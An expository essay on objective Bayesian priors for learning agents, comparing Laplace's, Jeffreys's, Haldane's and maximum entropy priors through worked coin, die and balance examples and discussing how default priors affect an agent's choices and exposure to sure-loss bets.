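# Objective priors and the design of learning agents

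## What a prior is and what a default prior would have to achieve

Bayesian inference is a method of learning from data in which probabilities represent degrees of belief. A learner starts with a probability distribution over the hypotheses it considers possible, called the prior. After observing data, it uses Bayes' theorem to revise the prior into a new distribution, called the posterior. The theorem does not determine the prior, so two learners with different priors can apply it correctly to the same data and reach different conclusions.

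Statisticians have looked for a rule to close this gap since the eighteenth century. *The Case for Objective Bayesian Analysis* (Berger, 2004) recounts that Thomas Bayes and Pierre-Simon Laplace gave every value of an unknown quantity the same weight, and that their approach, called "inverse probability", was central to statistics for most of the nineteenth century. The British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys refined it in the twentieth century, and others have since proposed other rules. A prior derived from such a rule rather than from someone's beliefs is called an objective prior or default prior. Learning agents are programs that choose actions based on what they have learned. The search for a rule matters in practice to people who build them, because someone has to supply the agent's prior, and the agent may act on it long before any data can correct it.

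### A coin with two possible biases

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of a learner who is certain that a coin lands heads either 40% or 60% of the time. This assumption, together with the assumption that the tosses do not affect one another, is the model. The parameter is the unknown quantity in the model, which here is the coin's bias. The likelihood is the probability of the data under each value of the parameter. After a single head, it is 0.4 for the lower bias and 0.6 for the higher.

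Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood and rescales the products so that they add up to one:

posterior(θ) = likelihood(θ) × prior(θ) / (sum of likelihood × prior over all values of θ)

If the learner starts at one half for each bias, the products after one head are 0.2 and 0.3, and the posterior is 0.4 and 0.6. To forecast the next toss, it averages the two biases, weighted by the posterior, and gets 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6, or a 52% chance of heads. Suppose a second learner starts at 0.9 for the lower bias, and both learners see ten tosses with seven heads. This result is about five times as likely under the higher bias. The learner that started at one half is now 84% confident in the higher bias, while the second gives it 36% and still considers the lower one more likely.

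Most parameters vary continuously, and the prior is then a curve whose area over any interval is the probability of that interval. The prior is proper if the total area is one. An improper prior has infinite total area, so it is not a probability distribution. The simplest example is a flat prior, which gives equal weight to every number from minus to plus infinity and so has infinite area however low the curve is. Bayes' rule often turns an improper prior into a proper posterior. Savage, Bartlett and colleagues (1962), in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference*, consider a potato on a balance whose errors have a standard deviation of one gram. If the balance shows 174.3 grams, the flat prior gives a posterior that is a bell curve around 174.3 with a standard deviation of one. But a proper posterior is not guaranteed, and Consonni, Fouskakis and colleagues (2018), in *Prior Distributions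 for Objective Bayesian Analysis*, tell users to check for one in each case. An improper prior also usually yields no forecast before the first observation, which is awkward for an agent that has to act at once.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual score for comparing priors is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. A forecast of one half has a loss of 1 bit whether or not the event occurs. A forecast of 0.9 has a loss of 0.15 bits if the event occurs and 3.3 bits if it does not. A forecast of zero for an event that does occur has an infinite loss. A learner's total loss is the sum of its losses over a sequence. Regret is that total minus the total loss of a competitor, usually the best member of some comparison class, chosen with hindsight.

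*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short proof that bounds a Bayesian learner's regret under log loss. The probability that the learner gives to a whole sequence is the weighted average of the probabilities that its hypotheses give to it. This average is at least as large as any one hypothesis's prior weight *w* times the probability under that hypothesis. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides shows that the learner's regret against that hypothesis is at most −log *w*. The coin learner that gives its two biases equal weight can therefore never fall more than 1 bit behind the better one, however long the sequence is and whatever produces it. The learner that puts 0.9 on the lower bias has a bound of 0.15 bits against that bias and 3.3 bits against the other. Because the weights have to sum to one, a designer can tighten the guarantee for one hypothesis only by loosening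 it for another.

Relative entropy is the average extra log loss from forecasting with the wrong distribution. If outcomes follow *p* and the forecaster uses *q*, it is the sum over outcomes of *p* × log(*p*/*q*). For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time and someone forecasts heads at 40%, their average extra loss is 0.117 bits per toss. The same formula measures how far data have moved the posterior from the prior, and several rules for default priors use it this way.

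### Coherence, or a rule for the starting point

Frank Ramsey in England, Bruno de Finetti in Italy and Leonard Savage in the United States developed the subjectivist position. They took a degree of belief to be a person's readiness to bet and required only coherence, meaning that the person must not accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone with 75% confidence in a proposition and 30% in its negation. That person will pay $75 for a ticket that pays $100 if the proposition is true and $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket pays, so the person spends $105 to receive $100. Beliefs that obey the laws of probability avoid such a sure loss.

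Coherence excludes very little else. After seeing a hundred ravens, all black, a learner with a certain prior can coherently become *less* confident that the next one will be black. A subjectivist may find that prior odd but has no grounds to call it irrational.

Objectivists do want such grounds. They also want the prior to be free from bias, so a learner with no reason to favour one possibility should spread its belief evenly. For a symmetrical die, subjectivists permit giving each face a probability of one sixth, while objectivists require it. *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules* (Kass and Wasserman, 1996) quotes a 1931 passage in which Jeffreys says that a body of data gives a proposition one and only one probability, and that a person who assigns another is simply wrong. He later treated the choice of prior as closer to a convention.

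Savage replied that nobody has managed to define "know nothing". A person who professes total ignorance of the potato's weight could still put roughly the right postage on it. And no one actually holds the flat prior over all numbers, if only because everyone knows that potatoes have positive weight. These are good objections to the flat prior as a picture of ignorance, but weaker objections to its use as a tool, and Berger mostly defends objective priors as tools. He describes a study for fuel-efficiency regulation with some 3,000 parameters, in which his team tried to elicit priors from statistically trained engineers. The work was slow and expensive, and different experts' distributions rarely even overlapped. In the end, the team used objective priors for most of the parameters.

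Berger makes modest claims for the philosophy of objective Bayesian analysis. He lists four things that people mean by the term, from a fully coherent objective theory of learning to a collection of useful methods, and calls the first "not attainable". He also grants that the choice of model usually affects the answer more than the choice of prior, so a default prior removes only part of the judgement, often the smaller part. Twelve years after Berger's article, Consonni and colleagues found that the field still had no agreed definition of its goal. Fienberg was blunter, writing in *Does it make sense to be an "objective Bayesian"?* of "the fruitless search for the objective prior".

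### Why the prior often washes out

Data often overwhelm the prior, and if they always did, much of this quarrel would not matter. If a learner gives positive weight to each hypothesis on a list, and one of them is true, the learner's forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability one. Sterkenburg gives the general theorem. In the coin example, when the true bias is 60%, each toss adds on average 0.117 bits of evidence for it over the 40% alternative. A learner who began by giving the truth one chance in a billion starts about 30 bits down and needs roughly 255 tosses to reach even odds, while a learner who gave it zero probability never reaches them.

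Suppose that someone's prior for the potato's weight varies by only a few percent over any ten-gram stretch between 100 and 300 grams, and is not enormously higher anywhere else. After the weighing, that person's posterior is very nearly the bell curve around 174.3 grams, whatever the other details of the prior. Savage thought the flat prior succeeds because it is a good approximation to many people's opinions. The approximation fails for someone who weighed what was probably the same potato yesterday, because that person's prior has a sharp peak.

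David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that the opinions of different observers merge too. If two observers watch the same endless stream of data, and neither rules out anything the other thinks possible, each can be certain that their forecasts of the entire future will converge. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* simulates a closely related case, a coin with a fixed 65% chance of heads. One observer starts with an 11% forecast of heads and the other with 89%. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss differ by about one percentage point, but their probabilities for some events concerning the long-run frequency of heads still differ by 0.23. That gap shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of tosses, so it would take about 340,000 tosses to reduce it to 0.01.

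Savage attributed whatever objectivity science has to the convergence of opinions as evidence accumulates. But he noted that this convergence is not uniform, meaning that after any given body of evidence, some coherent opinions remain far apart.

### Why an agent cannot wait for it

Kass and Wasserman conclude that it is dangerous to trust any default prior when the sample is small relative to the number of parameters. Every agent starts with a sample that small and has to act before it has much more data. If it keeps meeting new situations, its data may always be sparse relative to the number of parameters.

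An agent also sees only the results of its own actions. Suppose an agent can play two slot machines. It knows that the first pays a dollar on half of its plays. The second pays a dollar on 80% of plays, but the agent's prior leads it to expect only 40%. If the agent always plays the machine that looks better, it never plays the second one and so never gets the data that would correct its estimate. An agent that plans further ahead will try the second machine a few times, but the number of trials again depends on the prior, and an unlucky run can end them too soon. The merging theorem doesn't help, because it assumes that agents see the same data, and two agents with different priors will choose different machines and then see different data.

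Finally, some errors leave an agent no chance to learn from them. Suppose that an action gains 1 unit if it is safe, and otherwise costs 1,000 units and prevents the agent from ever acting again. If the agent's prior probability of disaster is one in 10,000, the expected result is a gain of about 0.9 units, and the agent takes the action. If it is one in 100, the expected result is a loss of about 9 units, and the agent holds back. If the agent can find out whether the action is safe only by taking it, it has to decide from its prior alone.

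### How a default can fail

So a default prior for an agent has to be judged by how it affects the agent's behavior before the data outweigh it, and by how other parties can manipulate it. They may do so by redescribing the problem, offering bets, supplying adversarial data, or being agents that the learner has hypotheses about.

The oldest problem with giving possibilities equal weight is that the answer depends on how they are described. If a square's side is between 1 and 4 centimetres, equal weight for each centimetre of side gives a probability of 1/3 that the side is under 2 centimetres. Equal weight for each square centimetre of area, from 1 to 16, gives 3/15, or 1/5, for the same squares. Kass and Wasserman think the analogous problem for finite lists of possibilities is less serious in practice, because a scientist's judgement picks out a sensible level of detail. That is fair, but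 it brings back the judgement that the rule was meant to replace, and in an automatic system an engineer may have chosen the description for other reasons.

Subjectivists themselves use bets to test priors. An agent that has a proper prior and updates it correctly is safe from the sure loss in the two-ticket example. An improper prior is not a probability distribution, so it does not automatically give the same protection.

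When data are hostile, an opponent chooses what the learner sees. Sterkenburg describes the extreme case, for any learner that a computer can run. The opponent runs a copy of the learner, reads its forecast for the next binary digit and supplies a digit that the learner gave a probability of one half or less, so the learner loses at least 1 bit every time. A program generates the whole sequence, so some forecaster would have predicted it without any loss, and the learner's regret against that forecaster grows without limit. The bound of −log *w* still holds, but it covers only hypotheses with positive weight, and this forecaster cannot have had any.

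Unlike hypotheses about a coin, hypotheses rich enough to describe whole worlds can contain agents. Some of those worlds may have inhabitants who could work out that a learner elsewhere gives their world some weight and acts on its predictions. These inhabitants would then have a motive to make the predictions accurate until a false one would benefit them.

A default prior can also reflect somebody's values. One way is through the loss function, which specifies how bad each action would be under each hypothesis. In *The Bayesian Way*, Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025) rank actions by expected loss under the posterior. This expected loss is proportional to the sum of loss × likelihood × prior over the hypotheses. Because loss and prior enter the sum only as a product, doubling a hypothesis's prior weight relative to the others has the same effect on the agent's choices as doubling every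 loss under that hypothesis. An observer who sees only those choices can't tell whether the designer considered a flood likely or considered it very harmful.

Values can also enter a prior through the choice of which parameters matter most. Reference priors, the statistician José Bernardo's refinement of Jeffreys's rule, require the user to rank parameters in advance by how important they are to learn about. Consonni and colleagues point out that changing this ranking can change the prior, even when the model stays the same.

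The remaining route is the designer's attitude to risk. A designer of the coin learner who wants the smallest worst-case regret bound will choose equal weights and accept a bound of 1 bit for either bias. One who is fairly sure of the lower bias and cares about average performance may prefer a bound of 0.15 bits for that bias and 3.3 bits for the other. The two designers could agree on every fact about the coin and still choose differently, because one minds the worst case more.

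## Laplace's and Jeffreys's priors for a coin of unknown bias

The oldest rule for choosing a prior is to give every possibility equal weight. Statisticians call this the principle of indifference or the principle of insufficient reason. The result depends on how the possibilities are described, as with the square described by its side or its area. Kass and Wasserman take an example from the statistician Glenn Shafer, who asks whether there is life in orbit around the star Sirius. Life gets a probability of 1/2 if the possibilities are "life" and "no life", but 1/3 if they are "life", "planets but no life" and "no planets".

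### Equal weight for every bias

Let θ be a coin's bias, meaning its chance of landing heads, and suppose that it could be anything from 0 to 1. Indifference then leads to the uniform prior of Bayes and Laplace. After *r* heads in *n* tosses, the posterior is proportional to θ^r × (1 − θ)^(n − r), and the forecast for the next toss is the average of θ under that posterior:

probability of heads = (r + 1)/(n + 2)

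This formula is Laplace's rule of succession. It gives 1/2 before any toss, 2/3 after one head, and 4/5 after three heads in three tosses.

*Objective Bayesian Inference and its Relationship to Frequentism*, by Berger, Bernardo and Sun, describes a subtler argument that Bayes gave for the same prior. He applied indifference to something observable, the number of heads. In three tosses there can be 0, 1, 2 or 3 heads, and the uniform prior on θ gives each of these totals a probability of 1/4. But this argument runs into the Sirius problem again, because someone could equally well be indifferent between the eight possible sequences of heads and tails and give each a probability of 1/8. That is the same as being certain that the coin is fair, so this person will learn nothing from the tosses and will forecast 1/2 after any run of heads.

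A uniform prior also gives different answers when the coin is described by a different quantity. Suppose a second learner, who knows no more than the first, describes the coin by φ = θ², the chance that two tosses both land heads, and gives φ a uniform prior. The first learner gives a probability of 0.5 to a bias below one half. For the second, a bias below one half means a φ below one quarter, which has a probability of 0.25. Ghosh (2011), in *Objective Priors*, makes the same point about σ and σ², where it is even less clear which of the two should get the uniform prior. The learners' forecasts also differ. The second expects heads with a probability of 2/3 before any toss, and 5/6 after three heads.

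According to Berger and colleagues, Laplace held that one should apply the rule in a parameterization where the different values really are equally likely. Choosing that parameterization again requires the user's judgement.

### Jeffreys's rule

Jeffreys (1946), in *An invariant form for the prior probability in estimation problems*, proposed a rule that gives the same answer under every description. It starts from the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the data discriminate between nearby parameter values. To calculate it for one toss, take the logarithm of the probability of the result, find its slope as θ changes, square the slope, and average over the possible results. A head has probability θ, so the slope of its logarithm is 1/θ. A tail has probability 1 − θ, and the slope is −1/(1 − θ). The average of the squares is

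I(θ) = θ × 1/θ² + (1 − θ) × 1/(1 − θ)² = 1/θ + 1/(1 − θ) = 1/(θ(1 − θ))

The Fisher information from one toss is 4 for a fair coin and about 11 for a coin with a 0.1 probability of heads. Extreme biases are therefore easier to tell apart. Distinguishing 0.50 from 0.51 takes about 2.6 times as many tosses as distinguishing 0.10 from 0.11.

Jeffreys made the prior proportional to the square root of the Fisher information. For a coin with bias θ, this is 1/√(θ(1 − θ)), and dividing by π makes the total area one. The curve is lowest at one half and rises steeply towards 0 and 1. It assigns about 20% probability to a bias below 0.1, compared with 10% under the uniform prior. Geometrically, the distance between two nearby biases measures how easily data can tell them apart, and the prior gives equal probability to intervals of equal length under this measure.

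The proof that the rule is invariant takes a few lines. Let φ be any other smooth, one-to-one description of the same parameter. By the chain rule, the slope of the log probability with respect to φ is its slope with respect to θ, times dθ/dφ. Squaring and averaging gives

I(φ) = I(θ) × (dθ/dφ)², and so √I(φ) = √I(θ) × |dθ/dφ|

The standard formula for converting a density on θ to a density on φ also multiplies by |dθ/dφ|. So a learner who applies Jeffreys's rule to φ directly gets the same prior as one who applies it to θ and then converts. If the two learners above both used Jeffreys's rule, they would agree that the bias has a probability of 0.5 of being below one half.

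Invariance alone does not single out this prior. Kass and Wasserman point to other invariant rules, and Ghosh derives one of them. Robert, Chopin and Rousseau (2008), in *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited*, find it curious that Jeffreys offered so little other motivation when he introduced the rule in his book. Later statisticians supplied more, including that in well-behaved models with one parameter, a one-sided interval with 95% posterior probability also contains the true value in close to 95% of repeated experiments. The discrepancy shrinks like 1/n under Jeffreys's prior, where n is the sample size, compared with 1/√n under most priors. Jeffreys's prior also yields a code for sequences of coin tosses whose worst-case performance is close to the best possible.

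### Three heads in three tosses

Laplace's uniform prior is Beta(1, 1), and Jeffreys's prior is Beta(1/2, 1/2). A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior is proportional to θ^(*a* − 1) × (1 − θ)^(*b* − 1). After *r* heads in *n* tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is (*a* + *r*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*), as if the learner had started with *a* imaginary heads and *b* imaginary tails.

The biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed an improper prior proportional to 1/(θ(1 − θ)), which corresponds to zero imaginary tosses. Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, argues for it by imagining a population of people with conflicting beliefs about the chance of success, who all receive the same new evidence. Bayes' rule multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. Jaynes calls the population completely ignorant if this leaves the distribution of beliefs unchanged, and only Haldane's prior meets this condition for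 every factor.

| Prior | Proportional to | Before any toss | After one head | After three heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 1 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.8 |
| Jeffreys | 1/√(θ(1 − θ)) | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| Haldane | 1/(θ(1 − θ)) | none | 1 (as a limit) | 1 (as a limit) |

If the fourth toss lands tails, the log loss is 2.3 bits for Laplace's prior, 3 bits for Jeffreys's and infinite for Haldane's. Strictly speaking, Haldane's prior gives no forecast here, because the posterior stays improper until the learner has seen at least one head and one tail. The forecast of 1 is the limit of the forecasts from proper priors as those priors approach Haldane's.

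Jaynes thought that certainty after a few results could be reasonable. If a chemist finds an unlabelled compound in a jar and one small sample dissolves in water, the chemist concludes that the rest will too, and Laplace's probability of 2/3 for the next sample seems far too low. He also noted that updating Haldane's prior on one success and one failure gives Laplace's prior. On his reading, Laplace's prior suits someone who already knows that both outcomes are possible, and Haldane's suits someone who doesn't know even that. This explains the difference well, but the user has to decide which kind of ignorance applies.

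For such cases, Jeffreys instead proposed setting aside some prior probability for the two extremes, where all the objects in a population have a property or none do. Under a uniform prior on the make-up of a population of a million objects, a sample of 1,000 that are all alike leaves a probability of only about 0.1% that the whole population is alike. With a quarter of the prior probability on each extreme, one of the values he considered, the same sample gives odds of about 500 to 1 that the whole population is alike. For a coin that has landed heads three times in a row, this prior gives a probability of 0.93 that the next toss is heads. It is a reasonable prior for a learner looking for general laws, but it doesn't follow from indifference or from the Fisher information.

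Jeffreys was never fully committed to his own prior for the coin. Robert and colleagues report that in one passage he saw no strong reason to prefer it to the uniform prior, and in another he called both the uniform prior and Haldane's prior rather unsatisfactory.

### When the tossing stops

So far the number of tosses has been fixed at three. Suppose instead that the experimenter keeps tossing until the third head, and that the first three tosses all land heads. The data are the same, but Jeffreys's rule now gives a different prior.

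The reason is that the Fisher information is an average over everything that might have happened. In this experiment the number of tosses varies, with an average of 3/θ, and the information is the average number of tosses times the information in each:

I(θ) = 3/θ × 1/(θ(1 − θ)) = 3/(θ²(1 − θ))

The square root is proportional to 1/(θ√(1 − θ)), which is Beta(0, 1/2). A coin that rarely lands heads would require more flips and yield more information, so the rule moves weight towards low biases. After three heads the forecast is 3/3.5, or about 0.857, instead of 0.875. This prior is also improper, and a learner who uses it cannot make a forecast until the first head.

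The probability of three heads in a row is θ³ under either plan. The likelihood principle holds that if two experiments give proportional likelihoods, they should lead to the same conclusions about the parameter. A Bayesian with a fixed prior obeys this principle because the data enter Bayes' rule only through the likelihood. Jeffreys's rule violates it by taking into account results that never occurred. Lindley (2009), in *Comment on "Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited"*, calls this an error that Jeffreys might have recognized, since he attacked ordinary significance tests for the same fault. Jeffreys considered the bias a real property of the coin, and Lindley argues that ignorance of it "should not depend on how it was to be studied". Robert and colleagues agreed in their *Rejoinder* (2009) that the point was crucial and that they had missed it.

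Kass and Wasserman add that the order of the data now matters. Suppose a learner tosses the coin twice and gets two heads, then tosses until the next head, which comes on the first toss. If it takes its prior from the first experiment and then updates as usual, its final probability of heads is 0.875. Doing the experiments in the opposite order, with the same results, gives 0.857.

*Bayesian priors in sequential binomial design* (2006), however, treats the stopping rule as part of the evidence available before sampling and corrects the Jeffreys prior for it. This makes sense when somebody else designed the experiment, since a colleague who decides to wait for the third head may know that heads are common. It is much less convincing for an agent that designs its own experiments, because the agent's plan follows from what it already knows and so provides no new information about the coin.

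An agent that uses Jeffreys's rule can also lose money by changing its plans. The textbook section *The likelihood principle and reference priors* warns that priors from this rule depend on intentions, and an agent's intentions can change during an experiment. Suppose the agent plans to toss a coin three times, has seen two heads, and forecasts heads at 0.833. If it then decides to toss until the third head instead and recalculates its prior, its forecast drops to 0.8 without any new tosses. An agent that trades at its own forecasts might buy a ticket that pays $100 on heads for $83.33, change its plan, and sell the ticket back for $80. A trader who can prompt that change can therefore make $3.33 from the agent.

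The designer can avoid this by calculating the prior once, for a single toss, and keeping it when the plan changes. The agent then obeys the likelihood principle. But the designer has had to pick the single toss as a standard experiment, and there may be no equally obvious choice for an agent in a complicated environment.

### A balance with unknown errors

Jeffreys rejected the result of his own rule in one of the most common problems in statistics. Suppose the readings of a balance form a bell curve around an object's true weight μ, with an unknown standard deviation σ. With two unknowns, the Fisher information is a 2 × 2 matrix. Its diagonal entries are 1/σ² for the mean and 2/σ² for the standard deviation, and its off-diagonal entries are zero. The rule gives a prior proportional to the square root of the determinant, and so to 1/σ².

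Jeffreys preferred 1/σ. He had used it before 1946 for quantities that must be positive, because it keeps the same form for σ² or any other power of σ. His general rule also gives 1/σ for the spread if the mean is held fixed, and a flat prior for the mean if the spread is held fixed. Multiplying the two gives 1/σ for the pair.

Jeffreys rejected 1/σ² because the general rule that produces it underestimates the spread when there are many means. Suppose the balance weighs ten potatoes three times each. Each unknown weight adds a factor of 1/σ to the prior, so the general rule gives 1/σ^11, which pulls the estimate of the spread towards zero. Let S be the sum of the squared differences between each reading and the average for its potato. Under the general rule, the posterior average of σ² is S/28, whether the 30 readings come from one potato or ten. But S tends to be smaller with ten potatoes,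 because the learner has to estimate ten weights from the same number of readings. On average, the estimate is 1.04 times the true variance with one potato and only 0.71 times with ten. With 1/σ, the figures are 1.07 and 1.11. Jeffreys therefore recommended treating location parameters, such as these weights, separately from other parameters.

Symmetry does not determine which prior to use. Jaynes derived 1/σ by requiring that the prior stay the same when the location shifts and the errors stretch. In his version, stretching the errors does not change the mean. A calculation by Kass and Wasserman shows that the same kind of argument leads to 1/σ² if a change of scale also multiplies the mean, as switching from grams to ounces does. Jeffreys chose between the two priors by comparing their consequences. Even his repaired rule does not work for every problem, and an agent that relies on it to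 choose between slot machines can stay with the worse one for far too long.

### Priors by international agreement

This readiness to make exceptions fits badly with Jeffreys's early view that the evidence determines one correct probability. Kass and Wasserman document his move away from that view. The 1931 passage that stated it is missing from the 1957 edition of the same book. In 1955 he wrote that many equally good methods might turn up, and that scientists could then choose one by international agreement, as they had for units of measurement. Later editions of his *Theory of Probability* suggest that in a different world the International Research Council would decide. Jeffreys answered Savage's complaint about the phrase "know nothing" by questioning whether anyone needed a definition of it.

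Jeffreys still believed in an initial state of ignorance and gave equal probabilities to a finite list of hypotheses, but most of the field has followed him towards choosing priors by convention. Kass and Wasserman compare a default prior to the default option in a computer package, which users fall back on when they have nothing better. Berger and colleagues consider most attempts to define objectivity misguided, and look for priors that perform well and that statisticians "professionally agree to use".

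The choice between Laplace's and Jeffreys's priors can change what an agent does, so choosing a prior is only partly like choosing a unit of measurement. Agreeing on a prior does make different people's results comparable, as agreeing on the kilogram does. But a weight in pounds converts exactly into kilograms, and the choice of unit never changes which of two objects is heavier.

How often it does so depends mostly on the amount of data. Jeffreys thought that an ordinary change of prior mattered about as much as one extra observation, and the count of imaginary tosses agrees with this. For a coin with 5 heads in 30 tosses, Berger and colleagues get estimates of 0.188 from the uniform prior and 0.177 from Jeffreys's, a gap much smaller than the remaining uncertainty of about 0.07. Kass and Wasserman warn against trusting any default prior in small samples, but accept Jeffreys's rule and its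 variants as a standard when the data outweigh the prior. They admit that no straightforward test shows whether a sample is large enough. Comparing the results of two default priors is at best an indirect check, and they see no way around some subjective judgement.

They also warn about parameters near the edge of their range, where the choice of prior may matter even with a large sample. Suppose an agent has taken an action 1,000 times without an accident. Under Laplace's prior, the probability of an accident next time is 1 in 1,002, and under Jeffreys's it is about 1 in 2,002. The ratio stays close to two however long the safe run continues. If the action gains 1 unit when it is safe and an accident loses 1,500, an agent with Laplace's prior expects to lose about 0.5 units by acting again, so it stops. An agent with Jeffreys's prior expects to gain about 0.25 units and continues.

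## The maximum entropy rule for a die with a known average

Laplace's and Jeffreys's priors do not incorporate what a learner already knows about the quantity it is studying. Jaynes, a physicist, wanted a rule for turning such knowledge into a prior. His best-known example is a die whose rolls average 4.5 in the long run, compared with 3.5 for a fair die. The learner knows only this average and has to give each face a probability. Jaynes invented this "Brandeis Dice Problem" as a simple illustration of his method, as van Enk notes in *The Brandeis Dice Problem and Statistical Mechanics* (2014).

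The method can only use facts that Jaynes calls testable, meaning that one can check whether any proposed distribution agrees with them. An average of 4.5 is testable. The method can't use a remark that some sensible person was pleased to hear the average might be high, even though the remark may well be relevant.

Many distributions have an average of 4.5. A die that shows only fours and fives, equally often, has this average, and so does a die that shows a one on 30% of rolls and a six on the other 70%. Jaynes's rule picks the distribution with the most entropy among those with this average.

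### Entropy and the exponential solution

The entropy of a distribution is

H = −(sum over faces of *p*ᵢ × log *p*ᵢ)

Entropy is the average log loss of a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, so it measures how unpredictable the rolls are even to that forecaster. A fair die has an entropy of 2.585 bits, the highest possible for six faces. The die with only fours and fives has 1 bit, and a die that always lands the same way has 0 bits.

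The probabilities must add up to one and give an average of 4.5. The standard way to maximize H under these two constraints is to attach a constant, called a Lagrange multiplier, to each:

H + α × (sum of *p*ᵢ − 1) + λ × (sum of *i* × *p*ᵢ − 4.5)

At the maximum, a small change in any *p*ᵢ leaves this expression the same. With natural logarithms, its slope with respect to *p*ᵢ is −log *p*ᵢ − 1 + α + λ*i*. Setting that to zero gives

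*p*ᵢ = C × e^(λ*i*)

where C is e^(α − 1). Each face is therefore more probable than the one below it by the same factor, e^λ. The constraints fix λ at about 0.371 and the factor at about 1.449. From one to six, the probabilities are 0.054, 0.079, 0.114, 0.165, 0.240 and 0.347, and their entropy is 2.328 bits.

Jaynes supports this choice with a counting argument. Twenty rolls average 4.5 if they contain one 1, two 2s, two 3s, three 4s, five 5s and seven 6s, which is close to the maximum entropy distribution. These rolls can be arranged in about 168 billion sequences. Ten 4s and ten 5s also average 4.5, but they can be arranged in only 184,756 sequences. With enough rolls, almost all sequences with the right average have frequencies close to the maximum entropy distribution.

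The argument counts every sequence equally, so it relies on the principle of indifference. Jaynes accepts that it can't prove what a real die will do. If the observed frequencies keep differing from the prediction, he concludes that the die obeys a constraint that the calculation left out. He thinks the rule is most useful when it fails in this way, and gives an example from physics. By 1900, physicists who in effect maximized entropy for a given average energy were getting heat capacities wrong. The missing constraint was that energy comes in discrete levels, which became part of quantum theory.

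More seriously, the rule can prevent an agent from learning. Jaynes shows that if the only known fact is the expected number of successes in *n* trials, maximizing entropy over whole sequences makes the trials independent, with a fixed probability of success. He approves, because nothing in the known facts suggests that one trial affects another. But with this prior the agent learns nothing from earlier trials, just as it learned nothing when every sequence of coin tosses had equal weight. Applied to sequences of rolls, the rule still gives a six a probability of 0.347 after a thousand sixes in a row. For the agent to learn, its designer has to put a prior on the die's unknown long-run frequencies. These vary continuously, so entropy needs another ingredient.

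### The base measure

The obvious formula for a continuous quantity replaces the sum with an integral, but its value changes with the parameterization. Jaynes instead starts from a list of discrete points, makes it ever finer, and arrives at

H = −∫ *p*(*x*) log(*p*(*x*)/*m*(*x*)) d*x*

The base measure, *m*(*x*), describes how densely the points lie around *x*. Changing the parameterization affects *p* and *m* in the same way, so H stays the same. H is minus the relative entropy between *p* and *m*, so the rule now picks the distribution closest to *m* that fits the known facts. If the learner knows only the range of *x*, the result is *m*, rescaled. The designer therefore needs a prior before the rule can produce one, and Jaynes acknowledges that this is the old problem of describing complete ignorance.

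He tried to solve it with transformation groups, which are sets of changes that turn a problem into an equivalent one. Imagine two people estimating the rate of some random event, such as the clicks of a Geiger counter, with clocks that run at different speeds. A rate of *r* on one clock is *qr* on the other. Both people are completely ignorant of the time scale, so Jaynes requires them to use the same prior, *f*. They are also describing the same clicks, so their probabilities must agree once they convert the units:

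*f*(*r*) = *q* × *f*(*qr*)

Only a prior proportional to 1/*r* satisfies this for every *q*. It gives a rate between 1 and 10 clicks an hour the same weight as a rate between 10 and 100.

Jaynes trusts this indifference between problems more than Laplace's indifference between events, because he thinks the statement of a problem determines which changes leave it the same. This works well for clocks, but it helps much less when an agent's unknowns include how its users will behave, since no obvious change of units turns that problem into an equivalent one. Jaynes notes that part of the prior remains undetermined when a problem has fewer symmetries than parameters.

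The two halves of Jaynes's method can also be incompatible. If the learner takes 1/*r* as its base measure and knows the average value of *r*, the exponential formula gives a curve proportional to e^(−*kr*)/*r*, for some constant *k*. This curve has infinite area near zero, so no distribution maximizes the entropy. Haldane's prior for a coin causes the same problem if the learner knows the average bias. Jaynes rightly points out that nobody's ignorance extends over an infinite range, but then the answer depends on where the designer cuts the range off.

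In *Maximum Entropy, Fluctuations and Priors*, Caticha (2000) derives the same formula for entropy from four axioms, including that the choice of coordinates must not matter and that a learner with no new information must not change its beliefs. He calls the base measure a prior and concedes that "subjectivity has not been eliminated", but he considers the way the method processes information objective, as with Bayes' theorem.

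### The conflict with conditioning

Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony argued in 1971 that the rule conflicts with ordinary probability theory. A die with three faces, numbered 1 to 3, shows the problem. Without further information, the rule gives each face a probability of 1/3. If the learner then finds out that the die's long-run average is 2, the probabilities stay the same. If the average is 2.5, they become 0.116, 0.268 and 0.616, and if it is 1.5, they are the same numbers in reverse order. The probability of a two falls for every average except 2, because the three probabilities are always in the proportion 1 : *x* : *x*², and the middle one, *x*/(1 + *x* + *x*²), is largest when *x* is 1.

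This can't happen to a learner that updates by Bayes' rule. Its current probability for a two must equal the average of its probabilities after each possible report, weighted by how likely it considers each report. If no report can raise the probability above 1/3, that average can be 1/3 only if the learner is already certain that the report will be 2. So a learner that supposedly knows nothing about the die would have to be sure of its long-run average. Friedman, in *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes* (1973), calls this a difficulty "verging on inconsistency".

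The learner can also lose money. It will pay $33.33 for a ticket that pays $100 if the next roll is a two. A trader sells it the ticket, announces that the average is 2.5, and buys the ticket back for $26.76. The trader doesn't have to know the average when selling the ticket, because the trader profits if the average is anything other than 2 and breaks even if it is 2.

A learner with a uniform prior over all possible long-run frequencies of the three faces also starts at 1/3 for each face. If it conditions on an average of 2.5, its probabilities become 0.125, 0.25 and 0.625. An average of 2 raises its probability of a two to 0.5, because dice with that average can have any probability of a two from 0 to 1. These rises and falls balance, so the trader has no sure profit. A rival default, which *Invariant Equivocation* traces to Masterton, gives the same numbers here by taking the centre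 of mass of all the distributions that fit the facts, instead of the one with the most entropy.

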